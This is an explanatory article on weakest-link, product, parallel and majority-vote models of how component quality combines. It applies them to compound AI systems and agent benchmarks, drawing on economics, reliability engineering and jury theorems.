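# Weakest-link and complementary models of how AI components combine

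## What it means for a system's ability to depend on its parts

Weakest-link and complementary models are rules for predicting how well a whole works from how well its parts work. Economists developed them to explain the output of firms and countries, and reliability engineers use similar rules for machines. They matter for AI because many AI products now consist of several parts: a language model that plans the work, ordinary software it calls as a tool, and other AI models that do specialised jobs. Researchers call such products compound AI systems, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts them with a single model working in isolation. When one part is much worse than the rest, the whole does as badly as that part, or worse, under some of these rules, while under others the bad part makes almost no difference.

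A person photographs a sick houseplant and asks an assistant what is wrong with it and where to buy a remedy. A language model reads the request and sends the photograph to a second AI model that recognises plant diseases. It then passes the diagnosis to a search tool and writes an answer from the results. Each of these three is a component, a part that does one share of the work. Together they form a composite system, one whose result depends on several components. The language model is also the orchestrator, the component that decides which others to call and combines what they return.

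Industrial systems can have the same structure. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes an orchestrator for mines that works with three specialist agents, each with its own model, tools, operating procedures and knowledge base. One agent calculates equipment effectiveness and analyses downtime. Another uses a deep-learning model to forecast payloads. Engineers can update each agent without disturbing the others, so they have to choose which to update first. The best choice is the binding component, the one whose improvement would currently raise the system's performance most. Tests of the mining system cannot show whether the forecasting agent is the binding component, because it ran in a separate environment that the orchestrator could not reach during testing.

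Component quality, written q, is the probability that a component does its share to the needed standard. It depends on both the component and the job. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call today's leading models "jagged", meaning expert at some tasks and poor at others that most people find simple. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored about 2 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and about 1 below it on a set of visual puzzles. The same model could therefore be a strong component in one system and a weak one in another. Gemini was tested without help, and Morris and colleagues note that tools such as calculators and search engines could change its scores substantially.

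*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) defines quality, q, a little differently, as the share of a product's full value that remains, on average, after one worker's part in the job. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other 5, or one who always delivers 95 per cent of the value. When qualities multiply, the average result is the same for both kinds of worker, but it differs when workers back each other up. If two workers attempt the same job and the better attempt is kept, two all-or-nothing workers both fail about once in 400 tries, whereas two who always deliver 95 per cent still deliver 95 per cent. The formulas below use the all-or-nothing reading.

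### Rules for combining qualities

Suppose that the orchestrator and the search tool each have a quality of 0.95 and the plant-disease model has 0.50.

The minimum rule sets the system's ability equal to that of its worst component, here 0.50. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, trace the rule to von Liebig's law of 1840, that the scarcest resource limits a plant's growth, and to the later picture of a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest board.

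The product rule multiplies the components' qualities, so qualities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 give 0.451. It suits jobs where every step must go right and the components fail independently. Economists call it the O-ring rule, after the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Reliability engineers call an arrangement that needs every component a series system.

A weighted average multiplies each quality by a weight, with weights that sum to 1, and adds the results. Equal weights give 0.80. A weighted average is the right calculation when each request goes to only one component. If a third of users want help with planning, a third want a web search and a third want a diagnosis, 80 per cent get a good answer. If half want a diagnosis and the rest are split evenly between planning and search, 72.5 per cent do.

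Under the maximum rule, the system is as good as its best component, 0.95. This happens, for example, when the orchestrator uses only that component.

Redundancy needs one more formula. Suppose that all three components can attempt the diagnosis alone: the orchestrator may recognise the disease itself, and the search tool may find a matching photograph. In a parallel system, which needs only one component to work, the failure rates multiply instead of the success rates:

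1 − (1 − 0.95)(1 − 0.95)(1 − 0.50) = 0.999

That figure assumes that failures are independent and that something picks out the right answer when the three disagree. The second assumption is a large one for a question about a sick plant.

Two of the five results lie outside the range of the components' own success rates, with 0.451 below the worst and 0.999 above the best, because both assume that the components fail independently. If the two good components in the series system fail only on photographs that the plant-disease model gets wrong anyway, they cause no additional system failures, and the system succeeds half the time, as under the minimum rule. If no two components ever fail on the same request, it succeeds on only 40 per cent of requests. Overlapping failures make a parallel system worse. When the spare components fail on every case that the best one gets wrong, the success rate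 falls from 0.999 to 0.95, the maximum of the component rates. Engineers speak of common-cause failure when several components fail on the same case for a shared reason.

Now improve the system in two ways, separately: raise the weak component to 0.60, or raise one strong component to 0.99.

| Rule | Start: 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | Weak component at 0.60 | One strong component at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
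| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Product | 0.451 | 0.542 | 0.470 |
| Average (equal weights) | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.813 |
| Maximum | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Parallel | 0.99875 | 0.99900 | 0.99975 |

Improving the strong component adds nothing under the minimum rule, and improving the weak one adds nothing under the maximum rule. The other three rules respond to both improvements, but the weak component improves by 0.10 and the strong one by 0.04, so the gain per point is a fairer comparison. Under the average rule, a one-point improvement in any component raises the system's score by a third of a point. Under the product rule, it raises the score by 0.90 points for the weak component and 0.475 for the strong one. Under the parallel rule, neither upgrade changes the success rate much because the system already rarely fails. However, upgrading the weak component cuts failures per 100,000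 requests from 125 to 100, while upgrading the strong one cuts them from 125 to 25.

### One formula from worst to best

Economists often leave the choice among such rules open and put a dial on it. The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, is

F = (a₁q₁^r + a₂q₂^r + a₃q₃^r)^(1/r)

where the weights a are positive and sum to 1, and the exponent r is the dial. Statisticians call the same formula a power mean. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, uses it to model how an economy's output depends on electricity, transport, raw materials and other inputs, and lists its special cases. At r = 1 it is the weighted average. At r = 0 the exponent 1/r has no value, but as r approaches 0 the formula approaches the weighted geometric mean, in which the qualities multiply, each raised to the power of its weight. As r falls towards minus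 infinity the result approaches the minimum, and as r grows without limit it approaches the maximum. At both extremes the weights stop mattering.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, sigma = 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. With equal weights, the houseplant system gives the following results.

| r | Sigma | F | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
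| towards −∞ | towards 0 | 0.500 | minimum |
| −10 | 0.09 | 0.558 | |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | harmonic mean |
| 0 | 1 | 0.767 | geometric mean |
| 1 | infinite | 0.800 | average |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.912 | |
| towards +∞ | towards 0, from below | 0.950 | maximum |

A low r gives the worst component the most weight, as the arithmetic at r = −10 shows. Raising 0.50 to the power −10 gives 1,024, while each 0.95 gives only about 1.7, so the weak component makes up nearly the whole sum before the final root brings the result back to 0.558. Above r = 1, sigma turns negative and loses its everyday meaning. Jones notes that growth models usually leave out this range, and he compares its far end to a market of superstars, where the best performer sets the result.

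CES does not cover everything in the earlier table. A power mean always lies between the worst and the best component, so it can never reach the product's 0.451 or the parallel system's 0.999. With equal weights, the geometric mean of three components is the cube root of their product, so both rules rank any two upgrades the same way. But the two rules differ in how they treat added components. Ten components of quality 0.95 have a geometric mean of 0.95 and a product of 0.60. A power mean therefore does not capture the drop in quality from adding steps, which may be large for a system that calls many tools in a row.

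The value of r can greatly change the combined score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the same family to ten ability scores of a single model, GPT-5. The average of those scores is 58 per cent, the geometric mean is 16 per cent, and the harmonic mean is 0. The geometric mean depends partly on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. A smaller replacement would have given a figure below 16 per cent. Fourati calls the property that r controls compensability, the degree to which strength in one area can offset weakness in another.

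### Two meanings of "complementary"

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one, or a better one, raises the value of improving the other. Mathematically, the cross derivative is positive, so the gain from a small improvement in q₁ grows as q₂ grows. The minimum rule is the extreme case. If two components are both at 0.50, the system improves only if both of them do.

Researchers who study ensembles, which pool the answers of several models, and teams of people and AI systems call strengths complementary when they cover each other's weaknesses. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents the standard definition as a yes-or-no property, which a team has when its error on a set of cases is lower than both the person's alone and the AI system's alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*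 (2026) points out that the team's answer can differ from both the person's and the AI system's. A complementary team does better than the maximum rule above predicts.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) measures "strong complementarity" as joint performance minus the performance of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better, and warns against using the unaided person as the only benchmark. In its example, scores fall from 90 to 85 for people with AI help and from 80 to 70 for people without it. The lead over the unaided person grows from 10 to 15 even though both scores fell. If the AI system alone scores 75 throughout, the lead over the better of the two is 10 both times.

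The two meanings of "complementary" can conflict. Two diagnostic models that catch each other's mistakes have complementary strengths, but an economist would call them substitutes because improving one reduces the gain from improving the other. Suppose a component improves from 0.50 to 0.60 and has one partner. If the partner's quality is 0.50, the system gains 0.05 under both the product rule and the parallel formula. If the partner's quality is 0.95, the system gains 0.095 under the product rule but only 0.005 under the parallel formula. Kremer's example of a negative cross derivative is a second pilot who serves as a backup.

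From here on, *amplification* means that improving one component raises the gain from improving another, which is what economists call complementarity. *Substitution* means that a strong or spare component makes up for a weak one, so improving either is enough. It includes cases where the members of an ensemble or team have complementary strengths.

Amplification alone does not produce a weakest link. In the CES family, components amplify one another whenever r is below 1, because the cross derivative has the sign of 1 − r. The scarce input limits the whole only when r is below 0 (equivalently, sigma is below 1), the range that Jones finds plausible for inputs as different as electricity and transport. If the plant-disease model's quality drops to 0, the formula gives 0 with r = −1 but still gives 0.42 with r = 0.5, even though the components amplify one another in both cases.

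### Who holds which view

Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, take the weakest-link view of work with AI. They model production as a sequence of interdependent steps with a Leontief structure, the economists' name for the minimum rule. The substitution view underlies the practice of pooling several answers to one question, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* examines when pooling answers from copies of the same model achieves more than querying it once. Kremer applies the amplification view to workers. Morris and colleagues come close to it for a single model's abilities, since they expect great strengths in a few areas to affect society less while the model's general level stays low.

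## The weakest-link view: every part must work

The best-known example of this view is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle had thousands of components, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to one joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the seals failed to contain hot gas. The commission found no evidence that any other part of the shuttle had contributed, so better engines or computers would not have saved it.

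Two O-rings sealed the joint. The Presidential Commission described the second as a backup, so in principle the pair formed a small parallel system inside a very large series system. But both rings sat in the same joint, and the Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to factors including temperature, physical dimensions and reuse. A cold launch could weaken both rings at once, so the backup gave much less protection than an independent seal would have.

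### Kremer's production function

Kremer wanted his O-ring theory to explain, among other things, why wages and productivity differ so much between rich and poor countries. His formula gives the expected output of a firm whose product takes n tasks, with one worker on each:

E(y) = k^α · n · B · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. The bracket is the product rule, which turns small differences in skill into large differences in output. If a product takes ten tasks, a firm with workers of quality 0.95 keeps about 60 per cent of the possible value, and one with workers of quality 0.99 keeps about 90 per cent. Capital widens the gap, because firms whose workers seldom ruin the product find it worthwhile to use more capital.

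Many economic models treat skill as a quantity, so that two workers with half the skill can replace one good worker. Kremer assumes this substitution is impossible within a single production chain, and gives chefs, advertising copywriters and quarterbacks as examples. A restaurant that hires a second bad chef can serve twice as many dinners, but the share of bad dinners stays the same. Similarly, adding a second copy of a mediocre planning model to handle separate requests doesn't change the share of bad plans. The assumption fails when two workers attempt the same job and someone keeps the better result, which Kremer treats as a different kind of production.

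His central result is that total output is higher when workers of similar quality work together. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and there are two workers of quality 0.9 and two of quality 0.5. If the good workers form one team and the poor workers the other, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Two mixed teams produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Sorting produces more for any two unequal qualities a and b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)², which here is 0.16.

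Competition for workers produces this matching without a planner. A firm with a 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by replacing a 0.5 partner with a 0.9 one, while a firm with a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20 from the same change. The first firm can therefore pay more, so it hires the better partner. Economists call the result assortative matching. Kremer uses it to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, and why Charlie Parker played with Dizzy Gillespie.

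Now suppose that a company runs two AI products, each with one orchestrator and one tool. It can afford one orchestrator and one tool of quality 0.9, and must use components of quality 0.5 in the other two places. If each product receives 100 requests, the company completes 106 requests by putting both strong components in the same product and 90 by splitting them. It should therefore pair the strong tool with the strong orchestrator, even though the other product then fails on 75 of its 100 requests.

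This advice depends on scarcity. Parker could play in only one band at a time, but a company can run the same model in every product it sells, so sorting matters for software only when something limits the number of copies, such as the cost of calls to an expensive model. The advice also assumes that both components are necessary. If either component can do the whole job and the system keeps whichever answer is right, mixed pairs (0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90) do better than sorted pairs (0.99 + 0.75 = 1.74). The best arrangement also pairs the most skilled with the least skilled in Kremer's example of a backup pilot.

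Kremer also considers work done in stages, where a worker can spot a ruined item before spending more effort on it. The best workers then belong at the end, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. In an AI pipeline, the order of the steps changes the cost but not the success rate. Suppose two steps cost a dollar each and have qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the system notices a failure and stops. In either order, 45 attempts in 100 succeed, but an attempt costs $1.50 on average with the weak step first and $1.90 with the strong step first.

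Kremer imagines an economy in which the quality of every worker in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, falls by half. Output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the reward for greater skill in all the other tasks. Workers there have less reason to train, which lowers quality further. Similarly, the developer of an AI product might stop improving its search tool because the planner wastes most of the results.

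### Series systems and Lusser's law

Engineers reached the product rule before economists did. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, repeat a story that circulated after the Second World War about the V-1, a German missile. In the story, the first ten all exploded on the launching pad or landed too early, in the English Channel, although the developers had tried to use high-quality parts. They called in a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who derived the product rule for series systems. The rule, known as Lusser's law, is standard, but the date of its discovery is uncertain because APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities*, a trade-press article, instead connects Lusser with rocket work in the United States after the war.

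The law matters most for long chains. The table shows how often a chain succeeds when every step has the same quality.

| Quality of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 6,931 |

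A chain of 100 steps that each succeed with probability 0.99 has one failure on average, and the chance of having none is about 1/e, or 0.37. For a chain to succeed at least half the time, the average number of failures must be no more than about 0.69, so each step in a chain of 1,000 must succeed with probability of about 0.9993. If each step fails a tenth as often, the chain can be about ten times as long with the same success rate, provided that late steps are no more likely to fail than early ones.

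The number of steps in a job depends partly on how the job is described. Kremer points out that a waiter's work can be treated as one task with a quality of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the money) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Describing a job as more tasks does not make it riskier. An AI agent that makes forty tool calls may therefore have far fewer than forty separate chances to fail, and raising a benchmark score to the fortieth power can greatly underestimate its chance of success.

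### Where the minimum and the product disagree

A series system can be less reliable than its weakest component, so the proverb that a chain is as strong as its weakest link is too optimistic for such systems. With one component of quality 0.90 and twenty of quality 0.99, the system's success rate is the product of all the qualities, 0.74. Replacing the weakest component with a perfect one raises the rate only to 0.82, because the other twenty can still fail.

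A series system can be no more reliable than its least reliable part, and the houseplant system would reach that limit only if its parts' failures overlapped completely. *Product Rule*, a page in the software company PTC's reliability manual, gives the simplest case, in which two identical parts always fail together. Their combined reliability is R, the same as that of one part, whereas the product rule would give R².

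Under the product rule, the effect of improving a component depends on whether the improvement is measured in percentage points or in per cent. If S is the success rate of the whole system, raising component i's success rate qᵢ by one point raises S by S/qᵢ points, which is why a one-point gain helped most in the weak component of the houseplant system. Raising any component's success rate by one per cent, however, raises S by one per cent. Moving the plant-disease model from 0.50 to 0.51 is a 2 per cent gain, as is moving the search tool from 0.95 to 0.969, and either change lifts the system from 0.451 to 0.460. The weak component still has far more room to improve, since perfecting it would double the system's success rate, whereas perfecting the search tool would raise it by about 5 per cent.

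Developers who follow the minimum rule will therefore make different decisions from those who follow the product rule. For example, a system might have two components of quality 0.80 and 0.90.

| Change | Minimum rule | Product rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Raise the weaker component to 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Raise the stronger component to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Add a third necessary step of quality 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
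| Replace the stronger component with a cheaper one of quality 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

If the two upgrades cost the same, upgrading the weaker component is better under the minimum rule, and upgrading the stronger one is better under the product rule. The last two rows matter more in practice. Under the minimum rule, a developer can add steps and buy cheaper parts without loss, as long as nothing falls below the current worst component. Under the product rule, both changes make the system worse. Sorting strong components together helps under both rules, but more under the minimum rule, which gives 1.4 for the sorted teams in Kremer's example and 1.0 for the mixed ones.

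### Evidence from language-model agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reacting to the results. If the weakest-link view is right, agents should be good at single actions and much worse at whole tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and repeatedly finds this pattern. It concludes that being good at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on the whole task.

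Albayaydh and colleagues give the example of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which scores how well models choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Leading models do well on single exchanges, but their performance drops substantially when they must keep track of earlier steps or decide whether to call a tool at all. The review gives no pass rates for the two kinds of task, so readers can't use it to check whether the drop matches what the product rule would predict. Multi-turn tasks also require skills that a single call does not. For example, a model that fills in inputs correctly when it has all the values may still invent a missing one instead of asking the user for it, and the review cites a study that found models tend to do this. Part of the drop may therefore come from weak components that the simpler test leaves out.

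In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, a model plans a trip of several days. The plan passes only if it meets eight commonsense constraints and five "hard" constraints from the user's request, such as the budget. Constraints are not components, but a plan fails if it misses one constraint, just as a series system fails if one part does. Albayaydh and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6 per cent of requests in 2024, though it met individual constraints far more often. They report that later systems reached about 10 per cent with a reasoning model alone and about 65 per cent with the best combination of a model and external verification software. They took these figures from other papers and did not recheck them.

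Systems from 2026 do much better than GPT-4 did. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a group of cooperating agents passed 36.8 per cent of requests with five or more active constraints, compared with 2.1 per cent for ReAct, a widely used method in which one model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) made an agent confirm each requirement before moving on. The agent met 97.4 per cent of the hard constraints, and 93.8 per cent of its plans met all of their hard constraints. The corresponding figures for *ATLAS* (2025), an earlier multi-agent planner, were 82.6 and 74.4 per cent. These scores leave out the common-sense constraints, so they are not comparable with the 0.6 per cent. They do show that success need not stay near zero when a plan must meet every requirement at once.

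The TravelPlanner scores can also help distinguish the product rule from the minimum rule. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with and without loops that revise a draft plan. The table compares their pass rates with the two rules' predictions, which are calculated from the first two columns.

| Planner | Plans meeting all common-sense constraints | Plans meeting all hard constraints | Product | Minimum | Plans meeting both |
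| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No revision | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 35% | 20% or 25% |
| Revision for budget | 35% | 60% | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| Revision for all constraints | 55% | 60% | 33% | 55% | 45% |

The results all lie between the product and the minimum. After revision for budget they equal the minimum, so every plan with good common sense also satisfied the user's requirements. Failures overlapped, perhaps because some trips are difficult in every respect. The evidence is rough, since Nimasha and colleagues report a pass rate for the planner without revision of 25 per cent in one table and 20 per cent in another, and a third table lists a baseline at 10 per cent.

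Violations of the individual common-sense constraints show the same overlap after the planner revises for budget. Without revision, the planner met 88.9 per cent of the constraints, and 35 per cent of its plans met all eight. That is close to the maximum of 39 per cent expected if the constraints were independent. After revision, the planner met only 81.1 per cent of the constraints, yet 35 per cent of its plans still met all eight. Independence would allow at most 19 per cent if all eight apply to every plan. The revision must have added violations mostly to plans that were already failing.

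Common-cause failures are likely in systems whose parts are language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. As in the houseplant example, shared failures hurt a system that relies on spare components, but they harm a chain less than independent failures would.

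Lei, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Air*, asked AI systems to produce Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals and checked whether an ordinary receiver could decode them. The task has three stages: planning the protocol, computing the signal and configuring the transmitter. The researchers model success as the product of the stages' success probabilities, p₁p₂p₃, and argue that it falls towards zero even when each stage looks competent. Their own system, RadioMaster, adds a knowledge base, separate agents that can retry their own stage, and a simulated receiver that tests the signal before transmission.

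| System | Correct answers to radio questions | Script runs | Transmitter accepts it | Receiver decodes the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single language model | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| RadioMaster | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| RadioMaster without the knowledge base | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| RadioMaster without separate agents | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| RadioMaster without the simulated receiver | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

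The last three columns are nested, since a receiver can decode only a signal that the transmitter has sent, and the transmitter can send only what a working script produces. Dividing each rate by the one before it shows where the single model's attempts fail. About a quarter of its scripts run, the transmitter accepts nearly all of those, and the receiver decodes about 4 per cent of what the transmitter accepts. The poor overall result therefore comes from two very weak transitions out of three, rather than from small losses accumulating over many good stages.

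The single model looks competent only on the factual questions, where it scored 0.87. If each of the three stages had been that good, the formula would have predicted a success rate of 0.66. The actual rate was 0.01, so knowledge of radio was a poor measure of component quality for this job. For example, the models invented software commands and ignored the limits of the hardware. Lei and colleagues did not measure p₁, p₂ and p₃ separately, so their formula is plausible but untested.

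One comparison does match the arithmetic of a chain. When Codex, a coding agent, used engineering software to run and repair its scripts, the share that ran rose from 0.24 to 0.41, but the share of decodable signals stayed at 0.02 or below. If later stages lose the same proportion as before, a 70 per cent rise in the first rate also raises the final rate by 70 per cent, which would take 0.01 only to 0.017.

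The versions of RadioMaster with one part missing fit the weakest-link view less neatly. Removing any one of the three parts roughly halves the final success rate. If these losses multiplied, a system with none of the parts would still succeed about 11 times in 100, but the single model succeeds only once in 100. This suggests that the remaining parts partly compensate for a missing one.

Albayaydh and colleagues are cautious about explaining why sub-skills fail to combine. The cause may be how language models work, or training that rewards single steps more than finished tasks. Scoring may also exaggerate the failure, since a benchmark that accepts only perfect plans gives zero to a plan with one flaw as well as to a plan with ten.

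### Assumptions that critics dispute

The simple chain has a fixed number of steps. Kremer relaxes this assumption by letting firms choose how complicated a product to make, and finds that firms with better workers choose more complicated ones. The designer of an agent can make the same choice. If a task's value is proportional to its number of steps and a failed task is worth nothing, the best length is nine or ten steps at a per-step quality of 0.9, and about a hundred at 0.99. A designer with weak components can choose shorter tasks to avoid the very low success rates of long chains.

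The chain model also assumes that a failed step cannot be repaired. Suppose instead that the system detects every failure and retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success as before. A step of quality 0.99 then succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000, and a chain of 100 such steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time instead of 37. This gain depends almost entirely on detecting failures, because a silent error, a wrong output that carries no sign of being wrong, would not trigger a retry.

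Finally, the weakest-link view assumes that the work cannot bypass a bad component. In one of Kremer's examples, McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. He argues that trade restrictions can paralyse an economy because they stop firms from bypassing a bottleneck, which implies that the same bottleneck does less damage where firms can buy elsewhere. Similarly, a bad disease model does less damage if the orchestrator can diagnose the houseplant itself or call a second disease model. However, Kremer adds that a firm that makes its own inputs is exposed to a breakdown anywhere along a longer chain.

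## The substitution view: one part can cover for another

A system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts can do one another's work. Von Neumann gave an early mathematical treatment of this idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956). He thought that machine design should give as much attention to errors as to logic.

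His machine is a network of small switches. One kind, the majority organ, has three inputs and outputs the value carried by at least two of them. Each organ malfunctions with a small probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability at most η, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3η, which is more than η. Errors can therefore build up from one organ to the next, as they do in a series system.

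Von Neumann's remedy is to run three copies of a machine on the same data and take the result that most of them give. If the copies' errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong with a probability of 3η² − 2η³. The organ that takes the vote can also malfunction and reverse the result, so the probability of a wrong output is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If three copies of a component are each independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, a perfect majority vote cuts the error to 2.8 per cent, and a voting organ that malfunctions 1 per cent of the time cuts it to 3.7 per cent. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again brings the error to 1.4 per cent. Further rounds bring it to 1.03 per cent, where it stays, because voting can't reduce the error below the organ's own 1 per cent. With an organ that malfunctions 8 per cent of the time, the error settles between 10 and 11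 per cent. If the organ malfunctions in one case out of six or more, each round moves the error closer to 50 per cent, where the output is no better than chance.

A working machine also contains organs whose inputs ought to differ, and voting doesn't protect those. Von Neumann's proof for networks of every shape therefore needs organs that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Its construction also roughly triples the number of organs for each extra layer, so a machine ten layers deep would need about 59,000 of them. He called this impractical and proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines instead, with majority organs at intervals to reduce the errors. That method works only if the errors are scattered at random, so he shuffled the lines between stages to keep them independent.

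### How many parts must work

Reliability engineers call a system that works when at least k of its n components work a k-out-of-n system. If the components are independent and all have quality q, its success rate is

P = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components from n. With k = n the formula gives the product rule for a series system, and with k = 1 it gives the parallel formula. The table uses components of quality 0.9.

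| Components that must work | 3 components | 5 components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| 2 | 0.972 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.991 |
| 4 | | 0.919 |
| 5 | | 0.590 |

The same five components can together succeed almost always or only 59 per cent of the time, depending on how many of them must succeed. One success is enough when a right answer is easy to recognise, as when five models guess the password to a locked file. The houseplant assistant would have to take a majority vote instead, so it would need two right answers out of three, or three out of five.

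The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet worked out when such a majority does better than one of its members. *Jury theorems* gives two conditions for the simple version: voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must be right more than half the time. If they are also equally reliable, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as it grows. With voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. With voters who are right 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the result worse, and the figures for the same group sizes are 35, 25 and 2 per cent.

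The choice is harder when components differ in quality, because a simple vote counts weak and strong ones equally. Suppose that the three parts of the houseplant system, with qualities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, all attempt the diagnosis and the system needs two right answers. It succeeds 95 per cent of the time, as often as one strong component alone. The weak component affects the result only when the strong ones disagree, and then it is right half the time. If its quality falls to 0.40, the vote succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and the designer would do better to use one strong component alone.

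A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best component, even when the other components are good. With qualities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.90, the vote is right 98.8 per cent of the time, while the best component alone is right 99 per cent of the time. For three independent components, the vote beats the best one only if the best one's odds of failing (its chance of failing divided by its chance of succeeding) exceed the product of the other two's odds. Here the best component's odds are 1 in 99, which is less than the product of 1 in 81. Voting is still useful to a designer who doesn't know which component is best.

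### The price of accepting on one approval

A single quality score is too simple for components that approve or reject things, because they can reject something good or approve something bad. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how two organisational structures, a hierarchy and a polyarchy, combine these errors. In a hierarchy, a project goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one approves it, so the organisation accepts it only if every reviewer does. A polyarchy accepts a project as soon as any one reviewer approves it.

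Suppose the houseplant assistant drafts 100 diagnoses and 50 are right. A reviewing model approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, and the developer is considering adding a second, independent reviewer with the same approval rates.

| Arrangement | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Reviews carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 45 | 10 | 100 |
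| Polyarchy of two | 49.5 | 18 | 145 |
| Hierarchy of two | 40.5 | 2 | 155 |

The polyarchy works as a parallel system for right diagnoses and loses almost none of them. However, it accepts 18 wrong diagnoses, compared with 10 for the single reviewer and 2 for the hierarchy. If a right diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the polyarchy is worth 49.5 − 18c and the hierarchy 40.5 − 2c, not counting the resources used for reviews. The polyarchy is better only if c is below about 0.56. An assistant whose wrong answers kill plants should therefore require both approvals, while one that suggests possibilities for the owner to look up can accept either.

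Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of n members that accept a project when at least k approve. They applied the k-out-of-n formula separately to good and bad projects. A simple majority is the best rule if members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one and a random project would break even on average. The committee should require more than a simple majority if a random project would lose money on average and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the requirement should grow by less than the number of members added.

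Cost limits all of these arrangements. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough decision makers who each do better than chance can, in the right arrangement, decide perfectly. The Moore–Shannon theorem in reliability engineering similarly gets completely reliable systems from unreliable components. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, objects that this takes infinitely many components, which to an economist means an infinite cost. One more call to an AI model is usually much cheaper than one more human reviewer, so for AI systems the assumption that components fail independently is often the bigger problem.

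### Parts that fail together

Software engineers tried to apply von Neumann's idea to programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that the cost of writing every program several times limited its use. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting with the method again.

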